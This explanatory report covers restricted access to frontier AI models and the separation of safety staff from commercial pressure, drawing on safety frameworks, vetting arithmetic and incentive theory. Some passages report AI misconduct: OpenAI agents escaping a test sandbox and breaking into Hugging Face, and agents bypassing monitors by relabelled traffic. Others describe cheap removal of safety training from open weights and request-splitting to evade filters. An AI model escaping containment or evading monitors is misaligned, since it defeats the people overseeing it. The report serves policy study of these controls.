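# Restricting access to the most capable AI models and separating safety from commercial functions in AI companies: designs, precedents and limits

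## What the two controls are and why they are linked

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies mainly sell access to their models. People subscribe to applications such as ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses pay according to how much text their own software sends to the model and receives from it. A model that debugs a customer's code may also be able to find flaws that would let a criminal into a hospital's network. Developers therefore have to decide whether some customers should get less than the full product, which most software companies do not.

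Access restriction limits who can use a dangerous capability. Structural separation uses rules on reporting, pay, budget, appointment or legal form to keep the people who judge a model's risks independent of the people who depend on its sales. The two controls are linked because both apply to the decision to release a model.

### Holding a model and using it

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A fairly small amount of further training (fine-tuning) is often enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot monitor how the copy is used or take it back. Some developers accept this and publish the weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, describes a growing ecosystem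 of open models for research and commercial use.

Most of the strongest models stay on the developer's servers instead. Users send requests through an application or a programming interface and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can refuse it, log it, slow it down or close the account. This arrangement is called structured access, and without it the developer could not restrict who uses the model. A customer can still copy some of the model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

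Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers match their efforts to the access that users will get, so they fine-tune the model themselves if the company plans to release the weights rather than only offer an interface. A later decision to publish the weights can count as a new deployment that needs a fresh review. Stealing the weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief chooses who gets a copy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that eleven include rules for securing weights.

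### How a release decision runs

Such policies are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer publishes the dangers it tests for, the protections it will require and who makes the decision. They began as voluntary promises. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still uses the word "voluntary", though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI's framework is a good one to follow from start to finish because it identifies the person who signs. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework's thresholds to its Astra model that September.

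For the most dangerous models, the framework already applies during training. After training, every covered model goes through a set of automated capability tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that counts as a warning. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to find out what a determined adversary could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because outsiders may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. Where the automated scores leave doubt, the company can add what it calls deep dives, which can involve expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

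The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, compares them with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections once a model reaches them. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is at "High" if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological threat. It is at "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. The thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

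The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, gives two reasons to set thresholds in advance: they create accountability and make internal decisions more efficient. Another reason is that people argue differently about where a threshold belongs once a launch depends on it. Thresholds still leave room for argument. At OpenAI, a score above the warning level does not by itself determine the committee's finding, because the committee uses "holistic judgment" over all the evidence.

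If the model has crossed a threshold, staff choose safeguards to stop it from helping with or carrying out dangerous acts. OpenAI accepts three lines of argument that safeguards work against malicious users. The first is that the model refuses to help and keeps refusing under attack. The second is that monitors catch abusers before they do unacceptable damage. The third is that the people given access will not misuse the model. OpenAI calls this trust-based access and supports it with identity checks, usage rules for particular customers and gradual expansion from small groups to larger ones. Access restriction is one safeguard among several. A Safeguards Report records the choices, their measured effectiveness and the remaining risk.

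The advisory group can then recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's word. Before the model launches, a committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

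Other developers arrange the steps differently. Meta divides its process into three stages (anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; decide) and brings in senior decision-makers through a central review. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed, and some form of accountability mechanism in all twelve.

### Where commercial pressure comes in

Launch dates are the most obvious source of commercial pressure on safety decisions. By the time the last test results arrive, sales staff have made promises and the company has set aside computing capacity, so a bad result is much harder to act on than an early one.

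Safeguards themselves also cost money. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that new security standards for its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, capacity that could otherwise go to research or customers.

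OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this change opened the way for OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The report is right about the direction of the change but leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise overall risk, must announce it, and must stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI would be judging the risk of its own adjustment at a moment when it is losing customers. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

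Investors add longer-term commercial pressure. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI was preparing for an offering too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so the company can meet them comfortably only if sales keep growing fast. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that "market pressures" would help determine how long the companies' safety efforts last.

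Financial interests can also favour caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk disclosures in a filing of roughly 300, including a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that caused one would probably not survive it, and its shareholders know that. Companies also sometimes accept delays for the sake of caution. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, but Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that about a month later it made a small delay, of at least six weeks, to the first stage of training for its next model. Competition may have benefits too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, defends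 it on the grounds that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Why one control depends on the other

A restricted release offers a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. Vetting is the check of a user's identity, purpose and trustworthiness before approval. A company's safety function is the staff and bodies that assess a model's risks and advise or decide on its release. Its commercial function is the staff and managers whose success the company measures by revenue, growth or product launches.

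Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and it limits access to 500 vetted security firms that each pay $200,000 a year, or $100 million in total. Opening the model to 50,000 ordinary business customers at $20,000 a year each would bring in $1 billion instead, so the limit costs the company $900 million a year. The finance department can calculate that loss, but nobody can observe the attacks that the limit prevented. A manager who can lift the limit and also has a revenue target gains from lifting it.

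The company as a whole may lean the same way even when everyone in it is honest, because it can lose only what it is worth. Suppose wider access earns a company worth $50 billion an extra $900 million a year, but adds a 1% chance per year of a disaster that costs the world $200 billion. The company's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year, so it expects to gain at least $400 million. The world's expected loss is $2 billion a year, so the world is worse off unless customers get more than $1.1 billion of benefit beyond the price they pay. That is possible, since defenders use these tools too. These numbers are made up and others would give a different answer, but the gap between what a disaster costs and what the company can lose would remain, and the insurance warning in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the gap is real.

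So an access limit is weak if the people who can lift it aren't independent of the commercial side. A safety team also has more influence when access can be limited. If the only choice is whether to launch, the team has to block the whole product to restrict any of it, and few teams will win that argument often. If the company can also release to a vetted few, the team can propose that less drastic option, which the commercial side has less reason to resist. The drawback is that access can then widen in small steps, each too minor to fight over. An overseer who gives way at every step may end up serving the interests of the people it oversees, which scholars of regulation call capture.

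### Three questions that people run together

*Should anyone build the model?* Neither control answers this question directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Vetting customers would have made no difference, because this happened during testing. Developers have started to treat training as a separate decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In METR's comparison of policies, six companies set conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development.

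Access controls determine who may use a model, which can range from everyone to no one. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A developer's own staff are also users, and so, in a sense, are its research systems. Anthropic now plans to restrict its own access by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Structural separation keeps the decision to release a model inside the company, but some critics want it made elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with the decision but objected that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Separation would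 still matter if a regulator decided instead, because the regulator would depend heavily on what the company's safety staff find and are free to report.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the controls

No one has randomly assigned these controls to some AI companies and not others and compared the results, so the evidence comes from seven other sources.

- Arguments about incentives and threats can show what a control would have to get right in order to work, but not how often it does.
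- Records of deployed programmes, including older limits on drugs, pathogens and encryption, can show who got access, who got round the rules and how fast a restricted capability spread.
- Experiments on auditors and advisers can show that a conflict of interest causes biased judgement, usually among people with far less at stake than an AI executive.
- Statistical studies in finance can show whether separation goes together with better outcomes across many firms, though firms that choose separation may differ in other ways.
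- Accident investigations can reconstruct how a safety office lost an argument inside a real organisation, and they say little about the organisations where the same weakness did no harm.
- Governing documents can show who has the formal power to block a launch or dismiss a safety chief.
- Case histories of disputed releases can show whether anyone used that power when a launch was at stake, one company and one decision at a time.

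## Ways to restrict access to a capable model

Until 2019, developers of generative models mostly published them. OpenAI instead released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four versions over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Closed and limited releases became more common after that, as Solaiman found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

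Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured access* that a developer dealing with users at arm's length has to restrict how they use the model and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the model. The reason to keep the weights on the developer's own servers is to prevent such workarounds.

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels, from least to most open. The first is a fully closed system, which outsiders cannot use and may not know about. Next come staged release, hosted access through the developer's own website or app, access through a programming interface (API) that lets customers build the model into their software, and downloadable weights. At the last level, the developer publishes everything, including the training data. More open levels let outsiders examine more of the system but leave the developer with less control over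 it. Staged release fits the list awkwardly, since it is really a schedule for moving between the other levels. Developers can also choose whether to admit everyone or only selected users, for downloads as well as websites. Restricting who can download a model works only while every recipient keeps the file private.

### Three tiers, and who assigns them

Both schemes describe choices a developer makes about its own product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) instead proposes that outside bodies decide who may have access to a given capability. It argues that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, autonomous and able to cause harm.

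In a tiered access scheme, Tier 1 is for learning. Its systems are deliberately limited, so anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate. Tier 2 is for research and product development, and requires registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 holds systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use them, the weights stay off the public internet, and the operator logs all use and can revoke anyone's access.

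An assessor rates each system on four axes:

- Capability, which the assessor estimates from training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The last of these should dominate the line between Tiers 2 and 3.
- Autonomy, on a five-step scale. At the bottom, a system only answers prompts. At the top, it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.
- Domain, because the same ability can do more damage in biological design or aviation than in most other fields.
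- Usage and safety, meaning the purpose the developer declares and the evidence that the safeguards hold.

Each axis indicates a tier, and the system takes the highest of the four. For example, a homework tutor might be in Tier 1 for its intended use (education), Tier 1 for its low-risk domain, and Tier 2 for its middling abilities, but Tier 3 for autonomy because it can run for days and is authorized to spend a school's money. The tutor belongs in Tier 3, even though its ratings average less than 2.

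The rule prevents a developer from offsetting one dangerous feature with three harmless ones, or from getting a lower tier by calling the product educational. The drawback is that errors tend to place systems in tiers that are too high. If each of the four assessments had an independent 5% chance of overrating a system, about 19% of the systems that belong in Tier 1 on every axis would be placed in a higher tier.

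Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them themselves, which is fast, but nobody checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would audit the developer's evidence. That would take the decision away from people with revenue targets. But the body would need good tests, and they concede that the science of evaluation is young. They name the tests that should decide whether a model belongs in Tier 3, but not the scores that would put it there. In practice, most of the argument would be about those scores.

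### Vetting and its errors

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, breaks vetting into steps. The developer first decides which uses qualify. It then checks the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, much as a bank checks a new customer. After approval, it keeps checking that the user's requests match the stated purpose.

Checking the user is useful because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. That person can split a forbidden request into a series of such questions, each of which would pass a filter. Wybitul proposes that models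 refuse these questions by default and unlock them by category for verified users. An identity check, which costs under $2 per user, would unlock moderately risky topics such as gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certificate would unlock riskier ones. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries.

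*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological questions that models should or should not answer, recommends a similar division. Developers would remove one category of content from the training data and refuse it to nearly everyone, make another available to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leave the rest open to everyone. It adds that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI biosecurity.

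A good check on applicants can still admit some malicious users and refuse many honest ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them (0.1%) are malicious. The check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. Five malicious users get in, and the developer shuts out 1,998 honest applicants, or about 21 for every malicious one it catches. Other assumptions give quite different results.

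| Assumptions | Malicious users admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 1,998 |
| 1% of applicants are malicious | 50 | 1,980 |
| The check catches only 80% of malicious applicants | 20 | 1,998 |
| A stricter check catches 99% but refuses 10% of honest applicants | 1 | 9,990 |
| Malicious applicants can try ten times under new names | 40 | 1,998 |

The last row assumes that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, so 40% of malicious applicants eventually get in. Real developers can't fill in this table with any confidence, because they never see the malicious users who pass the check and stay quiet. An average catch rate can also mislead. If 90 of the 100 malicious applicants are amateurs who all fail, and five of the ten professionals succeed, the check still catches 95%, but all five people it misses are professionals.

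If vetting cuts the number of malicious users from 100 to five, it removes most of the damage from fraud, which adds up across criminals. It may do less against a pathogen, because one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each malicious user had a 10% chance of causing one, vetting would lower the overall risk from near certainty to 41%. If each had a 1% chance, the risk would fall from 63% to 5%. Vetting therefore helps most when the task is still hard for a malicious user who has the model.

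Vetting cannot stop an approved user from sharing a screen or a password, and it may exclude honest researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificate. It also links people's names to their questions, which creates a privacy risk.

The table leaves out people who never get to apply. R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that tiered access prevents defenders who weren't selected from scanning their own code with the restricted model, while attackers can use other capable models. Developers disagree about how many people to admit. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, contrasted the small group Anthropic admitted under Project Glasswing with OpenAI's preference for wider distribution and graduated safeguards.

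### Controls on approved users

A developer that knows who its users are can apply different safeguards to different users. OpenAI, for example, offered vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so they could look for bugs and study malware, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

The most robust way to restrict access is to train separate models, because an attacker can't extract knowledge that a model lacks, but Wybitul thinks that maintaining dozens of variants would be impractical. The developer can instead run one model and filter its answers. The filter sorts each answer into a category, and the system releases the answer only if the account has permission for that category. This spares legitimate users many needless refusals, but it doesn't stop an approved user who turns malicious. The filter is also often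 a smaller model than the one it checks, so a clever attacker may get something past it.

Usage limits cap how many requests an account can make. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) collected the documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) in May 2026. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day, and its highest allowed 4,000 a minute. Such limits slow down mass phishing and the bulk copying of a model's answers, but they don't prevent a single dangerous answer, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. OpenAI's tiers rose with the amount a customer had paid, from $5 to $1,000, so a criminal could pay to reach the top one.

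A developer needs logs to spot a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces, though logging doesn't directly prevent anything. OpenAI kept its monitoring logs for 30 days by default and let some customers opt for no retention. Google kept its logs for 90 days as standard and 60 for certain advanced models. If an attacker spreads a project over several months, a 30-day log never holds all of it at once. Logs also don't show what people do with the answers they receive.

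A developer can revoke access by closing an account or suspending a customer. This stops further use, but the user keeps every answer already received. The value of revocation therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices the abuse and whether it is willing to cut off a customer who pays a lot.

Staged release, the oldest of these methods, gives a developer time to watch a small group of users before admitting a larger one. It works only if the model doesn't leak between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked within 12 days, according to Solaiman. Developers also learn little from a staged release about harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts.

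A developer's own staff and its automated agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) often get a model first, with fewer safeguards. Software outside the model checks an agent's request to run a program or change a file against a list of permitted actions, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, limits the damage if the list is wrong. Of the four providers, only OpenAI sold a ready-made sandbox, and the others mostly left customers to build their own. Neither measure prevents harm from actions the agent is permitted to take, and sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

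A developer can limit each employee's access to what the job requires, log what employees do, and require a second person's approval before anyone copies the model's weights or switches off a filter. These rules work reasonably well against a single careless or disloyal employee, but less well against senior managers, who can usually change them.

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and found commercial technology in use for 15 of them, but rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari made the ratings alone, though a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven mechanisms in a sample.

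### Published weights and the case for them

Almost all of these controls stop working once the weights are public, because requests no longer have to pass through the developer's machines. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, for under $200 of computing. Such changes undermine testing before release, because tests of the original model provide little evidence about how altered versions behave.

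Before publishing a model, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though others may later train the model on it. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them, but a criminal can rent it.

Supporters of open weights made their case in a July 2026 letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 32 signatories when Xinhua reported it in *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), and Microsoft later counted more than 270. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that a wide community can examine an open model, find its flaws and build better safeguards, and that users can run it themselves, adapt it and keep control of their data. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points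 of failure and leave critical technology with a few companies, and that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers use advanced AI too.

Some signatories stand to gain, because wider use of open models could raise sales for chipmakers such as Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. But OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, also signed.

The dispute over open weights is mostly about the most capable models, since supporters of restrictions accept some open releases. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Toh and Jain would keep open weights in Tier 1 and part of Tier 2.

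Outside checking is the easiest benefit of published weights to replace. A developer can give independent researchers deep access without publishing the weights, and can then fix any flaw they find for every user. If the weights are published, attackers can keep using the flawed version after a fix is released. Local use and independence from the developer are harder to replace. A better interface doesn't help a hospital that may not send patient records to another company, and a customer of a closed model can always lose access. Restriction also accomplishes less if someone else publishes a similar model soon afterwards. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability.

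### Why evaluators need more than customers get

An evaluator needs to know whether a model can answer a dangerous question. Ordinary customer access may not show this, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

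Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, ideally from a version without refusal training and with its reasoning visible. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. Those probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but can calculate its likelihood from the probabilities. White-box access lets evaluators see and alter all the internal activity, which can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out.

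Useful information for outside evaluators includes what went into the training data, how the company will deploy the model, what its own tests found and how the safeguards work. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, which is rarely long enough to design a new test or repeat a failed one. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access that combine depth and information, and would reserve the highest for cases such as a sharp jump in capability.

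Giving auditors more access to a model isn't always worth the risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see. More queries and computing power helped more than a view of the internals when auditors measured whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped in a false answer. When auditors tried to detect lies by four language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes made them worse at recognising new kinds of lie. The auditors were simple and the models fairly small, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems, but they suggest that a company that refuses full access could sometimes make up for it by allowing more queries.

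An evaluator with deep access to a model could reveal how to bypass its safeguards, or use the unrestricted model for an attack. Evaluators therefore need vetting too, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that the intensive vetting deep audits now require will be hard to scale. To reduce the risk, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, work on the developer's premises, and interfaces that show the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers.

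The company that controls access also controls how closely outsiders can examine it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

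## Ways to protect safety staff from commercial pressure

A pay scheme can lead honest employees to neglect safety without anyone ordering them to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how, using a mathematical model of a person who has more than one task. In one example, a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores has a reason to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

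### How measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Suppose an employee spends m hours on work the employer can measure and s hours on work it can't. The employer offers

pay = b + a·x

where b is a fixed wage, x is the measured result of the m hours (with some random error), and a is the bonus rate. An hour of either kind of work is equally tiring. An extra measured hour earns a bonus and an extra unmeasured hour earns nothing, so with any bonus at all (a > 0) the employee does best by setting s to zero.

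If the bonus, a, is zero, the employee gains nothing by favouring either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly work up to a point for a fixed wage, and will divide that time as the employer asks. In a made-up example, the value of the work is s × m, where s is the hours spent on the unmeasured task and m is the hours spent on the measured one, so the work is worthless if either is missing. On a fixed wage, the employee works 40 hours, split evenly, and produces 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus, the employee works 50 hours, all on the measured task, and produces 0 × 50 = 0. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best bonus is therefore zero, even if the employer can measure the other task well.

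Most jobs are less extreme. Let k be the hours of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra measured hour. Let M be the value to the employer of one more measured hour, and S the value of one more unmeasured hour. A bonus is worth paying only if M − k·S is positive. If both hours are worth $100 and k is 0.5, M − k·S is $50 and some bonus makes sense. If the unmeasured hour is worth $300 instead, M − k·S is −$50 and the employer should pay none. When doing one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the case for a bonus is stronger.

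A frontier developer can count launches and revenue but not the accidents that careful testing prevented, so bonuses could lead staff who do both product and safety work to neglect safety. Paying everyone a fixed wage would avoid this, but the developer would lose the extra effort that bonuses bring on the product side. Holmstrom and Milgrom found a cheaper arrangement for an employer with two equally able workers and many small tasks. The employer gives each task to one worker and puts all the hard-to-measure tasks in one job with weaker bonuses. The other worker can then have strong bonuses without neglecting those tasks. This supports making safety a separate job even if everyone acts in good faith.

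This argument depends on the employer being able to split the work freely. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that output and quality can't always be separated, and their model of job design leaves out tasks that help each other. For example, an engineer who designs a training exercise for an AI model affects both its usefulness and its safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers only how people divide their effort, and leaves out managers who threaten to dismiss someone for bringing bad news.

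### Seven kinds of independence

A fixed wage alone does not protect a safety reviewer against pressure from a manager. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as its test of independence for AI companies. The test covers three kinds of independence, but an AI company can vary at least seven.

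The reporting line determines who reads safety staff's findings first and who appraises their work. If they report to the board, or to an executive without a sales target, a product manager can't soften a bad result before it reaches them. But directors and senior executives may still want to launch the model, and outside directors work part-time and know mostly what executives tell them.

Safety reviewers have less reason to fear dismissal if the chief executive must first get the board's consent or prove misconduct. The company can still punish them in quieter ways, such as denying them a promotion, or abolish their posts in a reorganisation. It also matters who appoints reviewers, because a chief executive who picks agreeable ones never needs to dismiss them. Reviewers who hope for a product job later also have a reason to be agreeable, so Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a cooling-off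 period before anyone moves from supervising a company to working for it.

Shares in the company act like the bonus in the model, since their value tends to rise with sales. Paying safety staff a fixed amount in cash removes their direct gain from a launch, but they could still gain from shares they already own. A company that pays safety staff less than engineers may also struggle to hire good safety staff.

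A protected budget prevents executives from punishing a critical team by cutting its staff or computing power. But the money usually still comes from the company's sales, so a team that holds up too many launches may shrink its own future budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a pooled fund that several developers pay into and an independent body administers. No company would then pay its own supervisors, though the supervisors would still depend on the industry for funding.

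Reviewers with access to information don't have to rely on the product team's account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week visit in which an evaluator from METR tested how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed them. A reviewer who had read only the monitoring policy would probably have missed this. But access doesn't give reviewers the power to act on what they find, and staff who know a reviewer is watching may move awkward discussions elsewhere.

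A reviewer with the power to delay or veto a launch can act without first persuading others at the company. But the company can define the power so narrowly that it never applies, and the reviewer may be reluctant to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A short delay is easier to use than a permanent veto because a mistake does less harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an outside body could extend.

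A separate legal form, such as a nonprofit parent or a trust that elects directors, puts some decisions outside the control of the chief executive and ordinary shareholders. But the company still needs staff and investors, who can threaten to leave. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, whose nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days.

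These protections depend on one another. A veto offers little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the person who holds it, and even a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss can do little without information.

### What an objection costs a reviewer

A calculation can help a company decide which protection to add first. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of the company's shares and has $1 million in unvested pay, which they lose if they leave. They find a problem that would delay a launch. The delay would reduce the value of their shares by 2%, and insisting on the delay carries a 10% risk of dismissal.

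The reviewer's expected loss on the shares is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. The expected loss from dismissal is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. On these numbers, protecting the reviewer from dismissal matters more than changing how much of their pay is in shares. A rule that cut the risk of dismissal from 10% to 2% would reduce the expected loss by $80,000, twice as much as replacing all the shares with cash.

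The order reverses if the reviewer owns more than $5 million in shares, or if the risk of dismissal is below 4%. An early employee of a fast-growing company could easily own that much, while a recent recruit probably wouldn't. A company might therefore need different protections for different reviewers.

A reviewer could also lose money by approving a dangerous launch. If the launch had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that halved the share price, the reviewer's expected loss would be $10,000, far less than the $140,000 cost of objecting. This calculation leaves out salary, reputation and conscience. Some people would object whatever they stood to lose, but a company that relies on such people has to keep recruiting them.

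### Three lines and an auditor

The three lines model is a common way to divide up risk work, especially in finance. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply it. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the AI model. They remain responsible for its risks, and the executive in charge of research or products has ultimate responsibility. The second line is mainly risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its work. The third line is internal auditors, who take no part in the company's core operations. They advise the board and tell it whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

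For example, if a developer wants to know whether a new model can write working malware, the research lead runs the tests and chooses the safeguards. Risk staff ask whether the testers tried hard enough. An auditor later checks whether the risk staff asked this and whether anyone acted on the answer. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of audit advises the board on how far to trust that estimate.

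Only the auditors are organisationally independent, because the builders and risk staff are both part of management. Risk staff may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence on auditing alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, however, and managers' perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

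A later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), sets out what the auditors would do. They would ask which dangerous abilities the company had decided not to test for, and challenge favourable readings of the results. They would sit in on meetings and interview staff to see whether the company was following its safety framework in substance or only completing the formal steps. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer whose research lead threatened to fire them for raising a safety concern could go to the auditors, who could take the case to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

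Most developers' safety frameworks promise little or no internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical choices, beginning with what to audit.

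| Level | What auditors check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, and how well refusals and filters hold up | Theft of the weights, and attacks invented after the audit |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | How dangerous the model would be if these failed |
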